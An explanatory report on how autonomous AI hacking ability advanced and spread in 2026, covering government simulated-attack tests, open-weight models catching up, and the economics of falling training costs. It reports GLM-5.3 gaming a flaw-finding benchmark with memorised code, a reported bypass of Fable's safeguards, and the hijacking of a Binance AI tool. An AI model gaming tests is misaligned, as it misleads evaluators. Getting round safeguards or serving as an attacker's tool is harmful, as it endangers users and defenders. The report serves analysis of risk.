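Taking over a company's computers requires many steps after the first break-in. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can do this with The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes an industrial control system.

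| Model | The Last Ones, completed runs | The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | Cooling Tower, completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | none |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not given | none |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not given | 3 of 10 |

The rise from three completed runs to six could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do that much better about one time in five. Its success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

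Both simulations were easier than an attack on a well-run company. They had no defenders watching the network and no defensive software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. It also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences. AISI planned to add active defenders to later tests.

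The tests may have understated the danger in one respect. AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes), and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit. An attacker who paid for more computing might have got further.

### Who had something to sell

Many of those involved had a commercial interest in how the model's abilities were judged. Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing participants $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written after their free use ended. It also sells Claude Security, which scans code for flaws, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

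AISLE markets its own system as an alternative to Mythos and advertises that it and Anthropic each discovered three of the new flaws in FreeBSD. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert who called Mythos "marketing hype", used AISLE's research as his main evidence and is also an adviser to the company. Semgrep recommends using conventional software to narrow the search before a model looks at the code, and it has a commercial interest in that advice because it sells such software.

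These interests are a reason to check the evidence. AISLE's evidence was easier to check than Anthropic's because AISLE published its prompts and the models' answers, so critics could see the hints it had given the models. Anthropic had a good reason for secrecy, but in April people mostly had to take its word. Stenberg and Mozilla are useful witnesses because they had to deal with the reports themselves, and false alarms wasted their time.

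### Which claims hold up

Anthropic's claim about building exploits is the best supported. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them measuring exploit building, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. AISI measured the length of hacking task a model can reliably complete, which had been doubling about every 4.7 months. Both models were well above that trend too.

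Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* argues instead that the latest models follow long-term trends and are not a sudden jump. But its example is a test of general programming, a skill that could improve steadily even if the ability to build exploits jumped. A model that gets slightly better at every step of a long task can go from almost never finishing it to finishing it often.

The claim about finding flaws holds up only in part. By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had indeed used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical. Epoch AI also counted publicly recorded flaws of that severity at 21 organisations, and found that the number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

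However, spending on the search rose at the same time, partly because Anthropic provided $100 million in free use. Epoch AI therefore cannot tell how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget, and no available benchmark was hard enough to measure this. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages here are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Four of the five "confirmed" flaws from the cURL scan were not security flaws, which counts against both claims, but five is a very small sample.

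In the tests, cheaper models could find some of these flaws with a good system around them. The results do not support the conclusion some readers drew from the announcement, that finding such flaws required a secret model. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore made more sense as a way to keep attackers from building exploits than from finding flaws.

Anthropic's warning of severe damage was a forecast that tests of the model alone could not confirm, because the outcome also depended on how quickly people repaired their software. According to Anthropic, the main obstacle had shifted by late May from finding flaws to checking, reporting and repairing them. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's repairs, and few open-source projects have nearly that many contributors. Open-source projects also had little time. According to The Decoder, Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing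 for Glasswing, said the real message was to prepare for models that outdo some of the best human experts, and predicted that within a year Mythos would "probably look quite dumb" beside newer models.

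## How Mythos-level hacking ability spread, and what followed

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to give defenders a head start. Four months later, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that built exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview in one of Anthropic's tests. A wave of serious security incidents followed in October, but it is unclear how much AI contributed to them.

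### From fifty partners to the public

For 63 days after the announcement on 7 April, only Anthropic's partners could use a Mythos-class model. The company released one, Fable 5, to the public on 9 June (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). Fable 5 passes questions about hacking and biology to another model, Claude Opus 4.8 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The public therefore got most of the new model's abilities, but was not supposed to get its hacking ability.

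On 12 June Amazon told White House officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. The White House responded with export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic found the rule too complicated to apply and withdrew both models entirely, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring the models the next day, as Moon reported in *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

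Like the encryption rules of the 1990s, the directive worked only on companies within the government's reach. Z.ai released the weights of an earlier model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June, while Fable was offline. GLM-5.2 was a weaker hacker than Mythos Preview, but anyone could download it. A few days later the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believed they could keep such abilities from malicious users.

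### How far behind open-weight models are

Britain's AISI measures how far an open-weight model lags by finding older closed models that perform about as well and comparing release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest would suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest would normally take someone with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was level with Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

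AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network than a closed model that was seven months old and had not been at the frontier even when it was released. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

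The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar estimate. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's hacking ability on par with that of Opus 4.6, released in February. It also found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but did not refuse any of the ten tasks that involved building an exploit.

In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due to be released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model averaged 17 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. But on ExploitBench it never got Chrome to run an attacker's code, which the best models did for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

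On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of further safety work because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The ExploitBench scores below give credit for partial progress towards an exploit. The government institutes measured all of them except GLM-5.3's, which Z.ai reported itself.

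| Model | Released in 2026 | Weights | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April, to partners only | Closed | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | April | Closed | 41% |
| GLM-5.2 | June | Open | 21–24% |
| Kimi K3 | July | Open | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Open | 54% |

Anthropic's own tests confirmed the main result. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, as Kumari reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). Chance could easily produce a gap that small. Because Anthropic sells closed models, it has an interest in presenting open weights as dangerous, but that is no reason to make its own model look ordinary.

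My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* explains that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training the base of GLM-5.2 further on a wider range of tasks. This more than doubled the score in two months. A lag measured in June was therefore a poor guide to the lag in August, and AISI had warned that its figure did not predict how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's jump.

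### Why the estimates differ

Anthropic's comparison suggests a lag of just over four months, from Mythos Preview in April to GLM-5.3 in August, or nearly five months if measured to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, however, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier on an index of hacking ability. Counting back from August, that matches the frontier in January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

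These estimates can both be right because they measure different skills. ExploitBench covers one kind of work on one part of one browser, while Epoch AI's index combines many tests. Model rankings can reverse between tests. CAISI found that GPT-5.5 solved more hacking puzzles than Mythos Preview, 71% against 66%, although it was far behind at building exploits for Chrome. GLM-5.3 may be closest to the frontier in the skill that ExploitBench measures.

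GLM-5.3 may also have seen some of the answers. The security company Irregular asked it to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code reconstructed from memory. A model that remembers the original program can spot what has changed. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it does not necessarily explain the gap between two models' scores, but it makes both scores less trustworthy as measures of finding new flaws.

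Open models tend to lag further behind on tests that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks covering many abilities, found them four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. CAISI similarly found GLM-5.2 well below Opus 4.6 on a programming test it had kept private, though the two were level at hacking. But memorizing test material cannot explain all of the open models' ability. In sessions with Anthropic's researchers, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read a visitor's files.

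The lag also depends on the success rate required. Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April and Kimi K3 in July, a lag of three months. But Kimi K3 succeeded in only one run out of ten, while the best closed models now succeed in six or seven. For someone who needs the attack to work reliably, open-weight models have not caught up. An attacker could keep trying, since ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one success, but on a real network the failures might set off alarms.

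An independent estimate from Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, falls in the middle. Lyptus used 291 tasks and found that open models trail closed ones by 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It also found that the length of hacking task the best models can complete has been doubling every 5.7 months, the same period as the lag. So when closed models can do a task that takes a human expert three hours, open models can do one that takes about an hour and a half.

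### Whether an open Mythos would have been "fine"

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open-weight models in the newsletter Interconnects, was sceptical of the alarm from the start. He argued in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that people had raised similar alarms about GPT-2 and GPT-4, and that a model as large as Mythos would be expensive to run. He guessed that it would need roughly a hundred specialised processors, at a total cost of some $10,000 a day. He also welcomed the delay before open models matched closed ones, which he estimated at 6 to 18 months.

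Both barriers turned out lower than he expected. GLM-5.3 came out within five months. Nobody needs to own the processors, because companies run open-weight models for customers and charge by the amount of text. In one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known Chrome flaws into an exploit at a cost of $20.40. The work took eight hours for the model and 20 minutes for a person.

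In early autumn, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, Lambert went further and wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. He thought attacks would have increased, but that this would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold and little had visibly changed.

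This argument overlooks the roughly five months of repairs before criminals could download GLM-5.3. In April, developers had fixed hardly any of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic's partners had been repairing software since then, and other developers had been scanning theirs with public models. A quiet September therefore shows that the world could cope with such a model after months of repairs, which is what Anthropic had hoped to achieve. A month is also a short time for someone to plan and carry out an attack and for others to discover it.

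Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, had argued the opposite in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Attackers can run an open-weight model unmonitored and retrain it for tasks such as finding unknown flaws or carrying on long romance scams with lonely victims. On this view, a somewhat weaker model that criminals control matters more than a stronger one that Anthropic can monitor and switch off. Saxe concluded that the debate should stop focusing on how to deny attackers access.

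### The October disclosures

Five major security problems became public between 16 and 23 October, and some people began calling the month "Black October". Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026) followed up on each. The worst was probably PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites. Amazon's decoy computers recorded someone trying to exploit it four days before its public disclosure.

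The attacks did damage, but less than the headlines suggested. Attackers tried PHP2Shell widely, but confirmed break-ins were much rarer because an exploit built for one target rarely works on another. One group took control of 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, including two at an organisation affiliated with the US government. Criminals also used flaws in Plex, a media program, to install cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's machines. Hacktron found no public reports that anyone had exploited a GitLab flaw with the maximum severity rating.

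AI's part in this is unclear. The researchers who uncovered the firewall attacks found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' systems, but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. Hacktron tested how quickly models could adapt the PHP exploit to a new target. Frontier models took hours, while the open-weight models it tried never succeeded. So if AI did help attackers in October, a closed model may have been more useful to them than an open-weight one, which weakens the case for blaming open weights alone.

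Lambert returned to the subject on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it, and noted that he was not a security expert. He admitted that he should have defined "fine". He now expected an expensive and turbulent period in which the whole industry had to change how it handles software, and "fine" was too mild a word for anyone who hadn't expected turbulence.

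Part of the disagreement comes from such words. Lambert quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Neither "fine" nor "disaster" is defined by a number, so people on both sides can look at 24 hijacked firewalls and think they were right.

Lambert's better argument is that many criminal groups run like businesses with a settled way of working, so a gang that makes its money from deceptive emails won't start building exploits just because a new flaw appears. That would explain why access to GLM-5.3 did not immediately produce a flood of attacks. It is less reassuring about groups that already specialise in exploits, or about governments that prefer to steal information quietly. On 14 November, Lambert wrote in *Interconnects* that he had still seen no major hack driven by a popular Chinese open-weight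 model, but that one would happen eventually.

### Turning published repairs into attacks

A fix to open-source software can help attackers before it helps users. Once the developers publish the corrected code, anyone can study the change to find the original flaw, but users stay exposed until they receive the update. In the past, few people had the skill to exploit the flaw before then.

Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could use public code changes to build exploits for Firefox. For each of six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, it gave the model access to the changes made after that version came out. The model built a working exploit every time, for roughly $1,000 each. A Firefox user could lose files from their computer just by visiting the attacker's web page. Each exploit took between 12 and 48 hours, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер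 Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report on the research.

The six-out-of-six result is less decisive than it sounds. Every exploit used the same unpublished flaw to escape the browser's protected area, though GLM-5.3 found it from scratch each time. Mozilla fixed the flaw on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it, so a new attack would need another way to escape. The model also failed to do the same to Chrome, after Epoch AI had spent about $100,000. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

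Anthropic had reported a similar experiment with Mythos Preview, which built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox repairs. The two results don't show that GLM-5.3 is better at hacking, because Epoch AI let it choose among all the repairs that followed a version, while Anthropic counted success for each repair. But by October, anyone with $1,000 could use an ability that Anthropic had limited to its partners in April.

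### The Binance theft

In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). If AI carried out the theft, it is by far the most expensive AI theft on record. The loss is about seven times all the AI-related losses that Americans reported to the FBI for 2025, so including it would greatly increase any total of the harm done by AI.

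Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of a Binance AI tool. Security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

On that account, the AI mattered as a weak point in the victim's defences, much as a careless employee might. A model with Mythos-level hacking ability did not make the theft possible, and withholding Mythos Preview would not have prevented it. The attackers may also have used AI to write their fake job offers or search for flaws without leaving a trace. Even if investigators proved this, it would remain unclear whether the theft would have failed otherwise. Cryptocurrency exchanges had a long history of large thefts before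 these models existed, so Lambert considers the industry a poor indicator of new harm.

### Whether the head start helped defenders

Firefox offers the clearest evidence that early access was useful. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in one version of the browser, and Mythos Preview later led to the 271 in version 150. Mozilla had found no kind of flaw that people could discover but the model could not. It argued that this favours defenders in the long run, because attackers who can spend months looking for one missed flaw lose their advantage once developers can find nearly all flaws cheaply.

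The October test gives reason not to expect this soon. Firefox had probably received more scrutiny from Mythos Preview than almost any other program, yet six months later a cheaper model kept finding the same way out of the browser's protected area. The flaw may have been in newer code, but if it was there in April, the search that found 271 other flaws missed it.

For the rest of the industry, the evidence is mostly the sharp rise in recorded flaws that spring. Those counts don't show how many users had installed the fixes, or how many of the flaws an attacker would have found.

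Comparing companies in Project Glasswing with similar companies outside it would be more informative. The outsiders also had good public models from April, so they would show how much of the rise was due to AI in general. But Anthropic chose partners whose software was widely used and gave them free use of the model, so the partners may have disclosed more flaws simply because they had more code and searched harder. Fewer successful attacks on their customers would be better evidence than more disclosures.

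Z.ai allowed a much shorter head start of two weeks, which is little time for a volunteer to repair a program that thousands of companies depend on. It worked with vetted security partners during the delay, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI still require registration for their strongest hacking models. Z.ai also said that it and Chinese security teams had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. When it announced the model, only 53 of these flaws were public, and it was still notifying many of the affected projects.

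Open weights can help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Lambert suspects most companies will adopt such models faster than attackers, who usually have less money. That seems plausible for a technology company with its own security team. But a critic quoted by The Next Web points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

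## Why a capability gets cheaper and reaches more people

The cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 fell by more than 99% in seven years. Better chips and training methods explain most of that fall, but not how Z.ai almost matched Mythos Preview at building exploits in about four months, because costs rarely fall that fast. Companies also learn from each other's models, and some give their own away.

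### What falling costs do

Developers spend money on compute, the calculations that train a model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two steps between the money and the finished model. Chips determine how much compute a dollar buys, and training methods determine how well a model performs for that amount of compute:

performance = methods(chips(money spent))

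Both steps improve over time, so training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper and more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A fixed budget also buys a better model than before, which they call the performance effect.

Everyone benefits from both effects, including the leaders. As an invented example, suppose a capability costs $100 million when a leading company first achieves it, and the cost then falls to a third of its previous level each year. About two years later, a smaller company can achieve it with $10 million. But by then the leader's $100 million buys a model that would have cost $1 billion at the start, so the leader has newer capabilities. Interconnects similarly describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

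The leader's advantage shrinks once there is little left to improve. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget can hardly improve the results. In direct competition, though, even a small lead can be valuable. For example, a slightly faster trading program can profit from a price difference before its rivals react.

### How fast training costs fall

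One way to measure the fall in cost is to compare what it cost to reach the same score at different times. The figures below for the image classifier and GPT-3 come from Pilz and colleagues, and those for GPT-2 come from Karpathy.

| Level of performance | Earlier cost | Later cost | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% accuracy at classifying images | over $1,000 in 2017 | $5 in 2021 | about 3.8-fold |
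| GPT-3 | at least $4.6 million in 2020 | about a tenth of that in 2022 | about 3.2-fold |
| GPT-2 | $43,000 in 2019 | $73 in 2026 | about 2.5-fold |

Better methods seem to have contributed more than better chips. The computing power that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, a gain of 1.4-fold a year. Better methods for recognising images halved the compute needed every nine months, a gain of 2.5-fold a year. Multiplied together, the two gains come to about 3.5-fold a year, close to the figure for the image classifier.

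The compute needed to reach a fixed capability may fall much faster than this. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that it falls about 16-fold a year by the median and 60-fold by the mean, before counting any savings from cheaper chips. The post compares the models that reached each level of capability, but it leaves out many closed models because only their developers know how much compute they used. If an omitted model reached a level early and with little compute, the later fall looks steeper than it was. Later models may also have been trained on the outputs of stronger models, and their compute figures don't include the compute used to train those stronger models.

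### The lag that falling costs would produce

The model also gives a rough forecast of how long a smaller developer has to wait. Suppose a capability costs C when the leader first achieves it, and costs fall by a factor g each year. After t years, the capability costs C ÷ gᵗ. A follower with 1/k of the leader's budget can afford it when

C ÷ gᵗ = C ÷ k

so gᵗ = k, and taking logarithms gives

t = ln k ÷ ln g

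If the follower has a tenth of the budget (k = 10) and costs fall to a third each year (g = 3), the lag is 2.30 ÷ 1.10, or about 2.1 years. The table gives the lag for smaller budgets and for the estimates in which costs fall faster.

| Follower's budget | Costs fall 3-fold a year | 16-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the leader's | 2.1 years | 10 months | 7 months |
| A hundredth | 4.2 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
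| A ten-thousandth | 8.4 years | 3.3 years | 2.2 years |

The lag grows slowly as the gap between budgets widens. A developer with a hundredth of the frontier developer's budget waits only twice as long as one with a tenth.

This calculation assumes that budgets stay the same, but Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier language models rises 3.5-fold a year. If the follower's budget grows by a factor h each year, the lag becomes ln k ÷ ln(g × h). With k = 10, g = 3 and h = 3.5, the lag is just under a year. The leader's spending in the meantime doesn't affect this lag, because that money goes toward newer capabilities.

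Someone with a fixed budget falls further behind the frontier over time. Each year's frontier models cost 3.5 times as much as the previous year's. If the cost of matching a given model falls threefold a year, that person waits about 1.1 years longer to afford each new year's models than the previous year's. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect rising investment to widen the leaders' advantage even as older capabilities spread.

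### The lags that researchers have measured

Actual lags have been much shorter than two years. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of three months since January 2023. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, was level with the best closed model of the time.

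In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed models by an average of four months that year. The lag may not have grown since the earlier estimate, which had a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months and used a different method. For each day of 2026 up to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. This test counted a near tie as catching up, and the estimate rose to six months when the open-weight model had to score higher.

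The gap in scores also suggests a longer lag. It averaged 8 points in 2026, and the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

The main objection to estimates of a short lag is that developers can train their models for public tests. Ihle (2026) found that the lag on private tests is nearly twice as long. Epoch AI accepts that such training may make its own figure too low. Epoch AI also cannot count models that companies don't release, so a lag measured from public releases can miss part of the leaders' advantage.

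Later estimates of the lag vary widely. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, published by yaroslavvb in June 2026, used a different index and found that the lag had shrunk from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months. In September, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, similar to its later figure for hacking. Developers probably have less reason to tune their models for furniture assembly than for a well-known index.

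Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that the time open models take to catch up has halved with each of three generations of language models. In the latest generation, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. But three generations are weak evidence of a trend, and they chose different benchmarks for each, partly by taste. Kimi K3 outscored Fable 5 on their tests, yet they preferred Fable for daily work.

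All these figures measure how long ago the leaders reached the followers' present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this lag from the time the followers will take to reach the leaders' present level. That second lag can only be forecast today, and it could be much longer than the first if the leaders have just made a jump.

### Why rivals catch up sooner than the formula predicts

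If costs fall threefold a year and budgets stay fixed, a follower four months behind the leader has about 70% of the leader's budget. Some followers have at least that much. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used about 40% more compute to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which it gave away, than Anthropic used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the closed model that Llama matched.

But most developers of open-weight models have far less money. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Developers with less money can keep up only if they avoid some of the costs the leader had to pay.

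One reason a capability gets cheaper and spreads is that followers can copy the leaders' methods. Leaders pay for many failed experiments, some of which a follower who knows what worked can skip. Even without the details, knowing that something is possible makes it worth trying. A small academic team came close to reproducing the protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Researchers also take their knowledge with them when they change employers.

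Copying has limits, though. A follower has to train its own model, which may take three months, and MiniMax and Z.ai still spend more on experiments than on final training runs. Leaders can also copy ideas from open models. Staff often move to the leaders, where junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Distillation probably helps followers more. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. This gives the weaker model worked examples that would otherwise be slow or expensive to obtain. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Google has also complained about distillation and says one actor sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts, according to Fast Company Middle East.

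DeepSeek openly distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, so the effect is easier to see there. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. On an easier mathematics test, the smallest model still scored 83.9%, compared with R1's 97.3%, so it lost much more of R1's skill at hard problems than at easier ones.

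Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, but not tenfold. If it cuts the cost to a fifth, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget can compete as if it had half the leader's budget. If costs also fall threefold a year, distillation shortens the follower's lag from 2.1 years to about eight months. If the follower's budget grows 3.5-fold a year as well, the lag falls to three and a half months. This last figure is close to the lag Epoch AI measured, but the inputs are rough, so the match may be luck.

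Once one developer catches up with the frontier and publishes its model's weights, a hospital, a student or a criminal gang can use the capability without training a model. Their main expense is running it. Stolen weights could spread a model in the same way.

### The cost of running a model

Running costs have fallen even faster than training costs. Epoch AI tracked the lowest price customers could pay for several levels of performance on six benchmarks over three years. The price of matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Prices for other levels fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, but the fastest falls were recent and may not last.

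These prices are per million tokens, but Epoch AI notes that the average length of an answer from reasoning models has grown about fivefold a year. If the price per token fell 40-fold while answers became five times as long, the price of an answer would fall only eightfold. Prices also include profits or losses, so they are only a rough guide to what it costs to run a model.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run at home, on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was about 6 months on one combined index, 7 on two knowledge tests and 12 in a ranking based on users' preferences.

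Memory limits the size of the model that the chip can run. The chip has about 30 gigabytes, and the program needs roughly 9 of them as working space. At about half a byte per parameter, the rest can hold a model with some 40 billion parameters. Long answers need more working space, so a model that reasons at length has to be smaller. Small models are also more likely to be tuned for particular tests, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer than the tests suggest. Even so, language models reached home computers without a specially built chip, as chess programs did.

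### From Q* to a standard feature

In November 2023, OpenAI's board briefly dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. Press reports then described an internal project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). According to unnamed sources, some OpenAI researchers had warned the board that the work might threaten humanity. The public evidence was modest, consisting of reports that the system could solve some school-level mathematics problems. Outsiders could not check the warning or test the system.

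Later reports linked Q* to o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI previewed on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model writes out long reasoning before it answers, whereas an ordinary language model starts its answer at once. In that reasoning, the model can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again. Developers train it largely by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, and reinforce the reasoning that leads to correct answers.

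Rivals had some warning of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI had already published related research, and that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing work on letting models think for longer. The Chinese company Alibaba released an open-weight reasoning model eleven weeks after the o1 preview. DeepSeek followed with R1, also open-weight, in January 2025.

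The table shows scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. The R1 score comes from Epoch AI's article on distillation, and the others from Epoch AI's study of gaming chips.

| Released | Model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini, OpenAI | Closed | 60% |
| November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba | Open | 56% |
| December 2024 | o1, OpenAI | Closed | 75% |
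| January 2025 | R1, DeepSeek | Open | 72% |
| January 2025 | R1 distilled to 32 billion parameters | Open | 62% |
| January 2025 | s1-32B, university researchers and partners | Open | 60% |
| April 2025 | o3, OpenAI | Closed | 83% |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-20B, OpenAI | Open | 62% |

DeepSeek released R1 four months after the first preview of o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1, although the o1 figure is speculative. The basic formula gives a lag of 2.1 years for a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI also describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

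But R1 was not quite as good on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose. DeepSeek closed the remaining gap only with an updated version in May 2025, eight and a half months after the preview. A model can also match another on tests well before customers find it as useful, though Cloutier and colleagues surely go too far in writing that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

Cheap copies appeared within days. A team from Stanford, the University of Washington and two other organisations made s1-32B by adding reasoning to an existing open-weight model, so it paid only for the extra training. An ordinary Alibaba model of the same size had scored 47%. Both s1-32B and the 32-billion-parameter version of R1 were small enough to run on one gaming chip, and both roughly matched o1-mini, which OpenAI had launched less than five months earlier.

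By summer 2025 reasoning had become a standard feature, and Microsoft, Mistral, LG and Xiaomi had all released small open-weight reasoning models. In August OpenAI released its own, gpt-oss-20B, which did about as well on these questions as the o1-mini it was selling eleven months earlier. By then OpenAI's o3 had reached 83%, so the leader had kept its advantage, as Pilz and colleagues' model predicts.

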